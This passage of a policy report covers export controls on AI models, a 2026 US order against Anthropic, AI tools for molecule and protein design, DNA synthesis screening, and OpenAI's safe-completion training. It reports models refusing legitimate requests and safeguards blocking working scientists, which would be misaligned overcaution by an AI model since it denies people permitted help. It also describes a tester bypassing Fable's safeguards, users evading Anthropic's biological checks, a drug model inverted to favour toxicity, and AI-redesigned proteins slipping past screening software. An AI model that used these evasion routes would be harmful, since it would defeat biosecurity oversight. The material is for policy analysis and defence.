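European law would treat a similar sale by a French developer somewhat differently. Article 4 of the EU's Dual-Use Regulation (2021/821), a catch-all provision, covers unlisted items, including software and technology, that may be intended for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, for missiles that could deliver them, or for a military end use in a country under an arms embargo. The developer needs an authorisation if national authorities inform it of such a use. If it learns of the use on its own, it must notify the authorities, who decide whether to require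 an authorisation, whereas an American exporter with the same knowledge automatically needs a licence.

The European control is narrower in other ways. Its awareness test is harder to meet than the American definition of knowledge, although member states may extend the requirement to exporters who have grounds for suspicion. "Military end-use" mostly means building or maintaining military equipment. Article 4 would probably not cover a spy agency's use of the model to sort intercepted messages, but American law has a separate control on military intelligence.

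### The order against Anthropic

The American government has used a catch-all control against AI models themselves. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving foreign nationals access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, as Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

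The letter relied on the control on military-intelligence uses. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this odd, because that control applies to a defined set of countries, while the letter covered foreigners from every country. Lutnick also identified no military-intelligence use that the models would serve. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), members of Congress asked the department to confirm its legal basis and say whether it had followed the required notice procedure.

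The underlying dispute, which Rozenshtein (2026) describes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was about the models' design. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both sides had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found a narrow weakness that revealed a few minor software flaws, which other companies' public models could also find.

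The restrictions lasted less than three weeks. On 26 June the department let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence. It had evaluated the "diversion risks" and found the safeguards appropriate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and Anthropic had promised to work with the government on standards for releases. Four days later the government lifted the restrictions on both models, as Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The government had used a power intended for particular buyers and uses to informally review one company's safeguards, and other developers had no published standard for what would pass.

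### Whether an answer can be an export

It was also unclear what Anthropic would have been exporting. Rozenshtein distinguishes a control on a model's weights from a control on its answers or on access to the running model. Weights fit export law best, but a hosted model's weights never leave the company's servers.

Remote access to a model is a doubtful legal basis for export controls. BIS advised in 2009 and 2014 that its regulations do not cover providing computing power over the internet. It took a similar view of hosted software that foreigners could use but not download, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its supporters thought existing law did not cover it. A company sued over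 the Anthropic order on 23 June, but the government lifted the restrictions a week later, so the court may never decide the question.

Controlling a model's answers would mean applying an output-level standard. Export regulations cover technology as well as goods, and define technology as information necessary for developing, producing or using a controlled item. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that this definition depends only on content. A detailed plan for a missile guidance system is equally dangerous whether an engineer or a chatbot wrote it.

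The article describes the Law Reform Institute's tests of public models from four American developers. The testers asked plain questions and did not try to trick the models. Every model produced information in at least one weapons category that would probably fall under the State Department's stricter controls on military technology. The institute did not build anything to check the answers, so the tests show that models will produce plausible restricted information, but not that the information would work.

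If a model's answer is an export, the company that runs the model is probably the exporter. Civil penalties for export violations do not depend on fault, so the company could be liable even if a user tricked the model into answering. This standard is far stricter than the one in *Cox*, which makes a supplier liable only for infringement it intended.

The exemption for published information greatly limits this idea, because the regulations don't cover information that is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Much of what a chatbot can explain about missiles or pathogens is in textbooks and journals, and the exemption would cover an answer that repeated it. OpenAI makes a similar argument in its defence that ChatGPT gave the Florida gunman only public facts, but in export control the law itself makes this a complete defence.

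Just Security points out that the exemption has limits. A model can combine scattered facts into a procedure that nobody has published, and an answer sent to one user is not itself a publication. The danger is probably greatest in these cases, because a novice who could not assemble the procedure himself gets the most help from a model that does it for him. A company would also find the law hardest to apply here. It would have to decide whether each answer contained anything new, classify it under technical rules, which can take an expert hours, and find out the user's nationality and location.

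Rozenshtein's theory about answers also cannot easily justify the order against Anthropic. Harvard Law Review notes that the letter named two models but did not mention particular answers or the controlled items they might help someone build.

The exemption covers published model weights as well as individual answers, so BIS does not require a licence for weights that can generate any number of new procedures. Officials could change this. They have already withdrawn the exemption from files that let a 3D printer make the main part of a gun, even if the files are on the internet. A similar exception for the most capable weights would at least require developers to ask permission before publishing, though it would probably be challenged on free-speech grounds.

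### Compute as a measure of danger

Training compute is useful as a legal test partly because a developer can calculate it and an official can check the figure against records of chips and running time, without knowing anything about the buyer. It also singles out the few companies that can afford enormous training runs, whose models are likely to be the first to have new dangerous abilities.

Training compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a particular model is. One of BIS's examples of a threat was a model trained on chemical compounds or biological sequences, and such models usually need far less training compute than the diffusion rule's threshold of 10^26 operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had set a reporting threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but the diffusion rule had no such lower threshold.

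The amount of compute needed for a given ability also falls as training methods improve. BIS acknowledged that better methods were one reason closed models were ahead of open ones. If the compute needed for some ability halves every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take about a tenth as many in a little over three years, well below the threshold. A developer can also train a small model on a large one's answers (distillation) and gain some of the large model's ability with much less compute. Officials could keep lowering the threshold, but the controls would then cover more and more harmless models.

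A compute threshold also does not account for how safely a model is designed. Under the diffusion rule, a developer that had removed its model's knowledge of nerve agents would have faced the same presumption of denial as one that had not. The rule did encourage buyers to protect the weights from theft, because the exception for listed partners required good security, but it gave developers no similar reason to make the model itself safer.

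Any list control also becomes less useful once foreign developers offer something similar. Transformer's opinion article *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* notes that Chinese developers released two models it calls comparable, Kimi K2.7-Code and GLM-5.2, around the time of the order against Anthropic. It concedes that this does not prove the models matched Mythos. Its conclusion that export controls can gain time seems right, and a few months could matter if defenders use that time to fix software flaws or prepare for an outbreak.

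### What an exporter can know

A catch-all control restricts exports for weapons use without limiting legitimate trade, but buyers who plan such use hide it. BIS cited reports of Chinese companies buying controlled chips through subsidiaries in other countries. Model weights can be sent as a file, without the hardware deliveries those companies had to arrange.

A buyer's stated purpose is even harder to check when the product is a general-purpose model. If someone orders a part for a centrifuge, the seller can compare the stated purpose with the part's specifications. A general-purpose model suits almost any purpose a buyer might state, so a false answer looks as plausible as a true one.

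Exporters can also benefit from not asking customers questions, though less than the file-sharing companies in *Grokster* hoped to. BIS publishes a list of warning signs, such as a customer who will not discuss what a product is for, and an exporter that sees one must investigate. An exporter that sees none can generally accept what the customer says. A developer could therefore sell weights through a short online form and learn very little that would trigger a licence requirement. The November 2026 rule's duty to investigate customers' ownership addresses this problem well for chips, and a similar duty could apply to anyone selling the weights of a highly capable model.

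A seller of weights can investigate the buyer only before handing over the copy, while a company that hosts its model can keep monitoring the customer and cut off access if it discovers a weapons project. A control based on use would therefore work best on hosted models, which BIS has traditionally not regulated. For weights, the government has to decide before the sale, when it may know little more than the model's size and where the buyer is based.

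## AI tools that design molecules and proteins

Some generative tools propose new molecules, proteins or stretches of DNA with properties that a scientist specifies. Drug companies use them to find medicines, but others could use them to find poisons or more dangerous germs. Many are trained with too little compute to reach the thresholds in export law. Evo 2, a DNA model that the nonprofit Arc Institute published with open weights in February 2025, took about 2 × 10^24 operations to train, a fiftieth of the diffusion rule's threshold. The treaties on chemical and biological weapons avoid this problem because they restrict substances according to their purpose, whatever tool somebody used to design them.

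### A ban based on purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and binds almost every country. According to *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from the Indian government's National Authority CWC, toxic chemicals and their ingredients count as chemical weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose and the "types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement.

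A list of banned chemicals would not have worked alone. Phosgene caused most of the gas deaths in the First World War, and factories now use it to make plastics. Chlorine, another gas from that war, disinfects drinking water. Banning both would have severely harmed the chemical industry, but armies could have stockpiled them if they were left off the list. Any list would also have missed agents that a government had kept secret or that nobody had invented yet. The convention's members added the Novichok nerve agents to its lists only in 2019, a year after an attack in Salisbury, England, but the purpose test had already made those agents illegal as weapons.

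The convention has three lists of chemicals to guide inspections, but the purpose test determines what is illegal. In a late negotiating draft held by the United Nations, the ban covers toxic chemicals in general, while the lists name those the negotiators had picked for verification. The first list contains chemicals such as sarin that have almost no peaceful use, and a country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total. Phosgene is on the third list, for chemicals that industry makes in bulk. Governments must declare certain activities with listed chemicals, and international inspectors can check the declarations. Export law combines a control list with a catch-all control in much the same way.

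Under the purpose test, police may use a canister of tear gas to break up a riot, but an army may not use the same canister as a method of warfare. Chayes, Meselson and Smith argue in *Proposed Guidelines on the Status of Riot Control Agents* that every riot control agent is also a toxic chemical under the convention and so falls under the test.

Intent is hard to prove, so the convention's limits on types and quantities give inspectors something to measure. A laboratory that tests antidotes may have a good reason to keep a few grams of a nerve agent, but not hundreds of kilograms. The test is less useful when a government can plausibly name a permitted purpose. In 2002 Russian forces pumped a sedative gas into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and more than 120 hostages died. Russia could call this law enforcement. The convention's members voted only in 2021 to declare that law enforcement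 does not cover spraying such drugs into the air.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 uses similar wording to ban germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. However, it has no lists of agents and no inspectorate, so a routine check is unlikely to catch a country that breaks it.

Both treaties apply a use-level standard that depends on intent. They bind governments, which must make the same conduct a crime for their citizens. Since both ban developing weapons, a person who designs a nerve agent on a computer in order to make it may already be breaking the law. The company or person that made the design tool is not breaking the law if it had no such purpose. Quantity is also not useful evidence when the dangerous thing is a file, because one copy of a design is enough.

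### The drug-discovery model that favoured toxicity

In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug company, showed how easily a design tool's purpose can change. A Swiss conference on new threats from chemistry and biology had invited the company to consider how others might misuse its technology. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) reports that when the researchers made their model favour toxicity instead of avoiding it, it took under six hours to propose about 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic. *Sean Ekins and Filippa Lentzos on a Teachable Moment for Dual-Use* (Patja, Sewell and colleagues, 2022) notes that some were predicted to be at least as toxic as the nerve agent VX. The researchers did not make any of the molecules.

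The researchers concluded that their field had paid too little attention to misuse. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) calls their paper a "wake-up call" for drug companies. Hendrix's *Researchers warn AI for drug discovery could make biochemical weapons* reports that the researchers proposed more ethics training for students and an industry code of conduct under which companies would train staff and secure their technology. They also briefed the White House's science office, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. All of these proposals relied on companies acting voluntarily.

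A drug company needs to predict toxicity so it can discard harmful candidates early. As with the coding tutor, honest users need the same ability that a criminal would misuse, so a design-level standard has to be based on something else, such as how well the company guards the tool.

Chris von Csefalvay, a computational scientist, thought the alarm was excessive. In *A different shade of grey* (2022), he calls AI-designed chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre" and adds that the world already has enough such agents. He has a point that AI may add little to a group's ability to make these weapons. A molecule predicted to be highly toxic may be unstable or impossible to make, and a group with the skill to produce a new nerve agent could probably produce an old one. New agents are still a worry because inspectors and chemical suppliers look out for the old ones on their lists. A new agent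 would be just as illegal but less likely to attract attention.

### Leaving dangerous data out of training

A design does no physical harm until somebody makes it. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) points out that AI-generated designs may not work, and that somebody has to produce and test them to find out. There are three main chances to intervene before anyone makes a design. A developer can choose what data to train on, a company that hosts a tool can choose its users, and a supplier of DNA can refuse an order. A Harvard report, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues' *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026), similarly treats biological data, biological AI tools and DNA synthesis separately in its chapter on prevention.

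The choice of training data is part of a tool's design. The Arc Institute trained Evo 2 without the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants, and reported that the model then performed poorly on such viruses. Leaving them out cost the institute little money, but it made the model less useful to people with good reasons to study those viruses, including those who develop vaccines and gene therapies.

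Two studies from 2025 disagree somewhat about how well filtering training data holds up once a model's weights are public. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about biological threats from a language model's training data. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing required and did not noticeably harm the model's other abilities. The model withstood much more attempted retraining than models with conventional safeguards, but it could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, by Black, Hanke and colleagues, examined Evo 2 and found that further training on the kind of data that had been left out restored some of the lost ability.

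The difference probably depends largely on how much suitable data a person can get. Scientists have published many viral genomes in open databases for decades, so people can still get them even if one model's developers leave them out of its training. Exclusion should work better for new data that laboratories have not yet published, but it would require cooperation from the scientists who produce the data, and a rule for AI developers would not cover them.

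Developers exclude data by choice. In July 2026 the White House issued a policy on dangerous biological research. According to the Congressional Research Service, the policy does not prohibit purely computational work, including building design software, unless the work involves an "entity of concern" such as a hostile country. The service also notes that Congress has not passed a law giving any agency broad powers over AI in biology.

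### Checking who uses a tool

A company that runs a design tool on its own servers can check users' identities and employers and reserve the riskiest functions for people who need them. This use-level control fits the purpose test well because the company can give a vaccine laboratory more access than it gives a stranger with no laboratory.

Most tools have no such control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. It also cites an assessment that rated 23% of the best-performing tools as having high potential for misuse. Of those, 61.5% were fully open source, so nobody can vet their users. Many of these tools come from university groups, which publish their code so that other scientists can check and extend it. These groups may also lack the money to run a hosted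 service or the staff to review applications.

There is much less evidence about how well vetting works where it exists. A recent example involves general chatbots, whose biology safeguards also depend on how they answer. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that people had got around its biological safeguards, including restrictions on users in certain parts of the world. They were "working scientists", and the company did not claim that they meant any harm. This shows that determined users can get past the checks. It also suggests that the checks were blocking legitimate research, since the scientists would otherwise have had little reason to evade them.

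Credentials are also an imperfect guide to intentions. The FBI concluded that the anthrax in the attack that led to *United States v. Stevens* came from an American government scientist, who would have passed any reasonable check. Vetting does more to stop amateurs, whom an AI tool can also help the most. It mainly burdens honest outsiders, such as a student or a scientist at a little-known institute in a poor country, who may struggle to prove that they are part of the profession.

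### Screening DNA orders

Biologists commonly order custom DNA from a commercial supplier or print it on a benchtop machine in their own laboratory. Screening takes place at this point and works like an output-level standard, since the supplier examines a sequence regardless of which tool, if any, designed it. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describe synthesis as the main chokepoint because it turns a digital sequence into physical material.

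To screen an order, the supplier first uses software to compare it with sequences from known pathogens and toxins. If there is a match, the supplier checks whether the customer has a legitimate reason for the order. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* finds that recent standards broadly agree on this approach, with an identity check for every customer and further checks for orders that contain a sequence of concern. As in the Chemical Weapons Convention, a list is used to identify the cases that deserve attention, but whether the customer may have the material depends on its purpose. Vaccine researchers, for example, can still buy dangerous sequences if they can explain why they need them.

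AI mostly threatens the first part. The Scientist's opinion article *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* warns that comparison with known threats becomes less reliable when AI can redesign a sequence while preserving its function. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues tested for Microsoft whether screening software would recognise AI-redesigned versions of known harmful proteins. Some products missed many of them at first. After the software companies improved their products, they detected an average of about 97% of the designs most likely to work. The team then entrusted its sensitive data to a biosecurity organisation that vets everyone who requests it.

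That good result shows that suppliers can repair their software quickly once somebody reports a weakness. But the researchers relied on computer predictions of which designs would work, and they tested software rather than companies. An earlier test of companies had a much worse result. In 2023, with the FBI's approval, researchers led by Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, placed orders that careful suppliers should have questioned, and 36 of the 38 suppliers sent the material. Better software would have made little difference at a supplier that used none or ignored its warnings.

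Supporters of screening do not expect perfection soon either. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) lists the 2030 targets of Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biological security. They include having more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers, and having 90% correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. Sentinel Bio also wants suppliers and governments to limit what they disclose, so that a criminal cannot easily tell which supplier is careless. This will make it harder for outsiders to judge whether the system works.

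Screening is cheap enough that many suppliers already do it voluntarily, according to *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank. AEI expects a legal requirement to lower the cost further through economies of scale and to stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Mehta and Hopkins are more worried about small suppliers, because large ones can absorb compliance costs more easily and could use the rules to keep rivals out.

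The benefit is much harder to estimate, since it depends on the chance of an attack that has never happened on that scale. If screening costs $100 million a year and a deliberately caused pandemic would cost $5 trillion, screening pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of such a pandemic by at least one in 50,000. Nobody can measure so small a change, but it isn't implausible. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares voluntary guidance, a condition attached to EU funding and a binding law for all suppliers. The binding law has the advantage of covering every supplier, since a criminal needs only one that doesn't screen.

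### Which screening duties are law

In early December 2026, no general duty to screen DNA orders was in force in any of the three main Western jurisdictions, although all three restrict certain dangerous pathogens and some exports.

| Jurisdiction | Screening today | Planned changes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Voluntary for most suppliers | Buyers with federal life-sciences funding must use certified suppliers, with full effect in October 2027 |
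| European Union | No EU-wide duty | A proposed law would cover all suppliers, with adoption expected in 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary, under government guidance from 2024 | Ministers are considering a law |

The American policy, which the White House issued on 5 November 2026, is the most advanced. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the policy's terms. To become certified, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA, using a service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must run only jobs that a verified service has authorised. The CITI Program's *National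 Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* notes that suppliers largely vouched for themselves under the 2024 framework that this policy replaces.

The penalties fall mainly on buyers. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the researcher's university. Universities therefore have a strong reason to supervise purchases, but private companies without federal funding and suppliers that sell only to them do not. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that about 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding.

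*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report based on coverage in *Science*, describes other weaknesses. Esvelt welcomed the policy but found some of its key wording vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the policy does not cover machines already in use, and that people can alter a germ without ordering synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubted that NIST would get enough money for all its new work. A later president could also withdraw the policy, because it is not a statute.

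Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening to suppliers whose customers have no federal funding. Mehta and Hopkins report that the Senate version, from Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, was the first bipartisan bill to require this. Scientists, technologists and former White House officials also called for mandatory screening in a June 2026 open letter, GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*. The Congressional Research Service says the letter's supporters included AI companies. Such a law would cost these companies little, because the duties would fall on DNA suppliers.

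The European Commission proposed its Biotech Act in December 2025. It would require screening by every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU, with fines of up to 5% of worldwide annual revenue, according to Mehta and Hopkins. The proposal also covers benchtop machines. It would create an advisory group to monitor new risks, including those from AI models in biology, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*. Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive* reports that health ministers first debated the proposal in June 2026.

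Britain's guidance on nucleic acid screening asks suppliers to verify every customer's identity and update the information every 18 months (*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). Suppliers that ignore the guidance face no penalty. The Star reported in August 2026 that ministers might amend existing laws to require screening (*UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*).

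National rules can affect suppliers in other countries. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American buyers account for 30% to 40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA, so foreign suppliers have a commercial reason to meet American standards. China has no national rules on screening, yet large Chinese suppliers such as BGI have joined an industry group whose members promise to screen.

None of these screening duties applies to the developer of a design tool. The Congressional Research Service observes that the new American policy places responsibility on suppliers and their customers, and not necessarily on developers. That makes sense as a way to catch dangerous orders, because a supplier can check a sequence no matter who designed it, even if they used an open-weight tool. But if a tool produces designs that screening software misses, its developer does not have to pay for better software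 or tell suppliers what to look for.

NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, Google DeepMind's experimental watermark for AI-designed proteins. The watermark is meant to leave a protein's function intact while giving DNA suppliers more information about where a sequence came from. A supplier could examine marked designs more closely or ask the tool's maker about the customer. A missing watermark would prove little, because the design might have come from a tool whose maker never adopted the system. Google DeepMind pays to develop the watermark, but most of the benefit goes to suppliers and the public.

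## Training a model to judge its answer instead of the user's intent

DNA screening can catch a dangerous design after a tool has produced it. A chatbot's developer can act earlier, by training the model not to give a dangerous answer. Until 2025, OpenAI mainly trained its models to consider what the user seemed to want. With GPT-5, released that August, it began training them to consider mainly what their answer would contain. This change moved OpenAI's internal rules from something like a use-level standard towards an output-level one.

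### Refusals based on apparent intent

Refusal training teaches a model to answer harmless-looking requests in full and decline harmful-looking ones, often in a single sentence. This works well when somebody openly asks for help with a crime, but *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) argues that it works badly when the purpose is unclear.

Their main example is a user who asks, in terse technical language, for the specifications of a circuit that will ignite a firework composition from a distance. OpenAI's o3, which had refusal training, gave a full answer with figures. When the researchers reworded the request to begin by asking how to light the material from a distance, o3 refused, although the user wanted the same information. The researchers call the new wording slightly more malicious, but it doesn't mention a target or a purpose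 either, so the model seems to have reacted mostly to the tone.

*From hard refusals to safe-completions*, OpenAI's shorter post about the research, points out that the user could be preparing a Fourth of July display, doing a school project or building explosives. A model that can only comply or refuse must either give the bomb-maker everything he asked for or give the display organiser nothing. OpenAI's policy staff faced the same choice for whole subjects. They could tell the model never to answer questions about virology, which would fail students and doctors, or allow such questions and risk giving somebody dangerous information.

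Refusal training also favours people who lie about their purpose. Yuan and colleagues note that people trying to get around a model's safeguards often pretend to be doing coursework or security research. If the pretence works, they get a complete answer, while an honest user who phrases a question clumsily may get none.

### How safe-completion training works

OpenAI first rewrote its policy on wrongdoing. Under the old policy, the model refused if the user seemed to want advice or instructions for a crime. The new test is "meaningful facilitation", which means that the answer would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. For example, a model may give a broad overview of well-known car theft methods, but not detailed directions. This is close to asking how much uplift the answer provides.

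The training has two stages. In the supervised stage, the developers attach the relevant written policy to a prompt and tell a reasoning model to consult it before answering. They record the model's reasoning and answer, and a second model with access to the policy filters out unsafe examples. The developers then train the new model to produce the remaining reasoning and answers from the original prompts without the policy, so it learns to apply the policy from memory.

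OpenAI had trained o3 in much the same way, but the examples for o3 taught it to choose between complying and refusing. The new examples include three kinds of response:

- The model answers directly if the request is harmless.
- If the policy restricts the subject without banning it, the model gives general guidance that nobody could follow as instructions. This is a safe completion in the narrow sense.
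- If the model cannot safely answer any part of the request, it declines, briefly explains why and suggests an alternative.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and receives a numerical reward for each. Two grading models score every answer between 0 and 1. The safety score, *s*, is 1 if the answer fully complies with the policy and 0 if it clearly or severely violates it, with scores in between for minor or borderline violations. The helpfulness score, *h*, can be high because the answer does what the user asked, or because it offers good alternatives and a well-reasoned refusal. The reward for answer *i* is the product of the two scores:

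r_i = h_i · s_i

The invented scores below show how this might work for the fireworks request.

| Answer | Safety (*s*) | Helpfulness (*h*) | Reward (*r*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full specifications | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| General explanation | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Explanation with slightly too much detail | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

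Because OpenAI multiplies the helpfulness and safety scores, a helpful but plainly dangerous answer gets no reward. If it added them instead, that answer would get as much reward as a safe but useless one. A bare refusal also gets little reward, so training encourages the model to find something useful that it can safely provide.

Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximising helpfulness while strictly following the policy, but the last row shows that the formula lets a large gain in helpfulness outweigh a small violation. Whether this happens in practice depends on how harshly the grading model scores small violations.

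GPT-5 declined to give any figures in response to the original fireworks request. It referred the user to safety standards, manufacturers' data and certified equipment, and offered to draft a list of questions for suppliers. This is much closer to a polite refusal than to a partial answer, though a professional could find some use for it.

### Results of the experiments

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. In a controlled experiment, they trained two versions of a model resembling OpenAI's o4-mini, one to refuse and one to give safe completions, and kept everything else the same. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. This second comparison is more realistic because both models were in public use. But GPT-5 also had different training data and greater overall ability, so some of its advantage may not come from safe completions.

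The researchers took about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT conversations and had each model answer every prompt four times. About two-thirds of the prompts concerned illicit behaviour, and the rest concerned hateful, erotic or sensitive personal content. An AI grader classified the prompts' apparent intent as benign, dual-use or malicious. AI graders also marked each answer as safe or unsafe under OpenAI's policy, and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4. The table compares the models with safe-completion training with those trained to refuse.

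| Measure | Benign | Dual-use | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, controlled experiment | Similar | Better | Similar |
| Safety, deployed models | Better | Better by 9 percentage points | Better by 10 percentage points |
| Helpfulness of safe answers, controlled experiment | Slightly better | Slightly better | Better by more than 1 point |
| Helpfulness of safe answers, deployed models | Better | Better | Much better |
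| Severity of unsafe answers, both pairs | Lower | Lower | Lower, with the clearest fall in high-severity answers |

The large gain in helpfulness on malicious requests mostly reflects how helpfulness was scored. A bare refusal scored 1, a refusal with safety advice scored 2, and concrete, appropriate alternatives scored 3, so a model could gain a point or two without helping anyone commit a crime. The grader also tended to label some arguably dual-use requests as malicious.

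Another AI grader, which did not see OpenAI's policy, rated each answer's harmfulness as negligible, low, moderate or high, based on how bad the harm could be and how likely it was. The safe-completion models' unsafe answers were rated moderate or high less often than the refusal models'. In the controlled experiment, though, the safe-completion model was slightly less safe than the refusal model on malicious requests about illicit behaviour. The researchers think these extra failures were probably minor.

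The results on biology are the most relevant to mass-casualty misuse. The researchers tested 620 prompts related to biological risk, including some that only looked dangerous. In the controlled experiment, the two models were equally safe, and the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher on helpfulness. GPT-5 Thinking did substantially better than o3 on both measures. Of GPT-5's unsafe answers, 14.7% were of moderate or high severity, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

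That is a big improvement, but 3.7% of GPT-5's unsafe biology answers were still highly harmful. These figures are shares of the unsafe answers, so they don't measure how often a user would receive a highly harmful one. Lower average severity is also less reassuring for answers about pandemics than for answers about shoplifting, because one sufficiently detailed answer about pandemics could do more harm than thousands of mild failures.

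OpenAI also recruited outside reviewers, which helps because the company had written the policy that the AI graders applied. Three to five reviewers compared each pair of answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing the policy or knowing which model had written which answer. In the controlled experiment, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, against 87% for the refusal model. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal model's answer more helpful 30% of the time, and the rest were ties. For the deployed models, they rated 90% of GPT-5's answers and 85% of o3's as safe, and found GPT-5's answer more helpful 56% of the time and o3's 32% of the time.

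The share of answers that reviewers called clearly unsafe fell by a third in the controlled experiment and by half between o3 and GPT-5. The evidence that safe completions make a model more useful without making it less safe is stronger than the evidence that they make it much safer. The reviewers had a good record on general professional tasks, but they may not have been able to tell whether a biological procedure would work.

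### Where intent still counts

OpenAI still takes some account of intent. Under the policy in the 2025 paper, a model should refuse anyone who clearly states a harmful purpose, such as blowing up a building, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

The same rule appears in the Model Spec, a public document in which OpenAI (2025) sets out how its models should behave. In the October 2025 version, the model should calculate the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre when a user asks for it, but refuse when another user wants the same calculation to help build the bomb. Refusing prevents very little, because the calculation is school geometry and the user can ask again without mentioning a bomb. OpenAI instead justifies the refusal on the grounds that helping someone who has announced a criminal purpose would implicitly endorse it.

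If the user's purpose is unclear and no other rule forbids the answer, the model should assume good intentions and help. It should never ask about the user's intent to decide whether to refuse, because a criminal would lie and an honest person might resent the question.

OpenAI appears to have kept this combination in 2026. It changed the Model Spec's refusal style to safe completion in September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The entries for the later updates of December 2025 and August 2026 list rules for teenagers and several other changes, but don't mention intent. OpenAI's safety tests also focus on outputs. In *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), a safety report on new versions of its models, the main measure for disallowed content is whether the model produced something the policy forbids. In tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, graders score whether the answers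 meaningfully facilitate harm.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of similar work that treats safety as producing safe and informative answers. Its own method keeps the boundary between requests a model should refuse and those it should answer, and is meant to make the responses more constructive.

Anthropic treats intent differently. Yuan and colleagues note that when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it had already reported preferring answers that were both helpful and within policy. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to consider the whole range of people who might send a particular request. The model then has to choose a response that would work well as a policy for all of them, without having to guess whether any one person is honest.

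Suppose one in 100,000 people who ask a certain type of question wants to do harm. If the question is about picking a lock, the model should probably answer, because a burglar gains little and the others include locksmiths and people who have lost their keys. If the question is about making a pathogen more contagious, the same proportion could justify refusing everybody. A stated wish to hurt someone would still matter under this approach, because it makes it more likely that the person asking wants to do harm.

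Anthropic's approach is a use-level standard based on foreseeable misuse by users in general. In practice it resembles OpenAI's approach, since both lead to one answer for many different people. Anthropic's approach weighs benefits and harms more explicitly, but it relies on the model to estimate who is asking, and nobody can easily check that estimate. An outsider can more easily check whether an answer follows a written policy.

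### One level of detail for everyone

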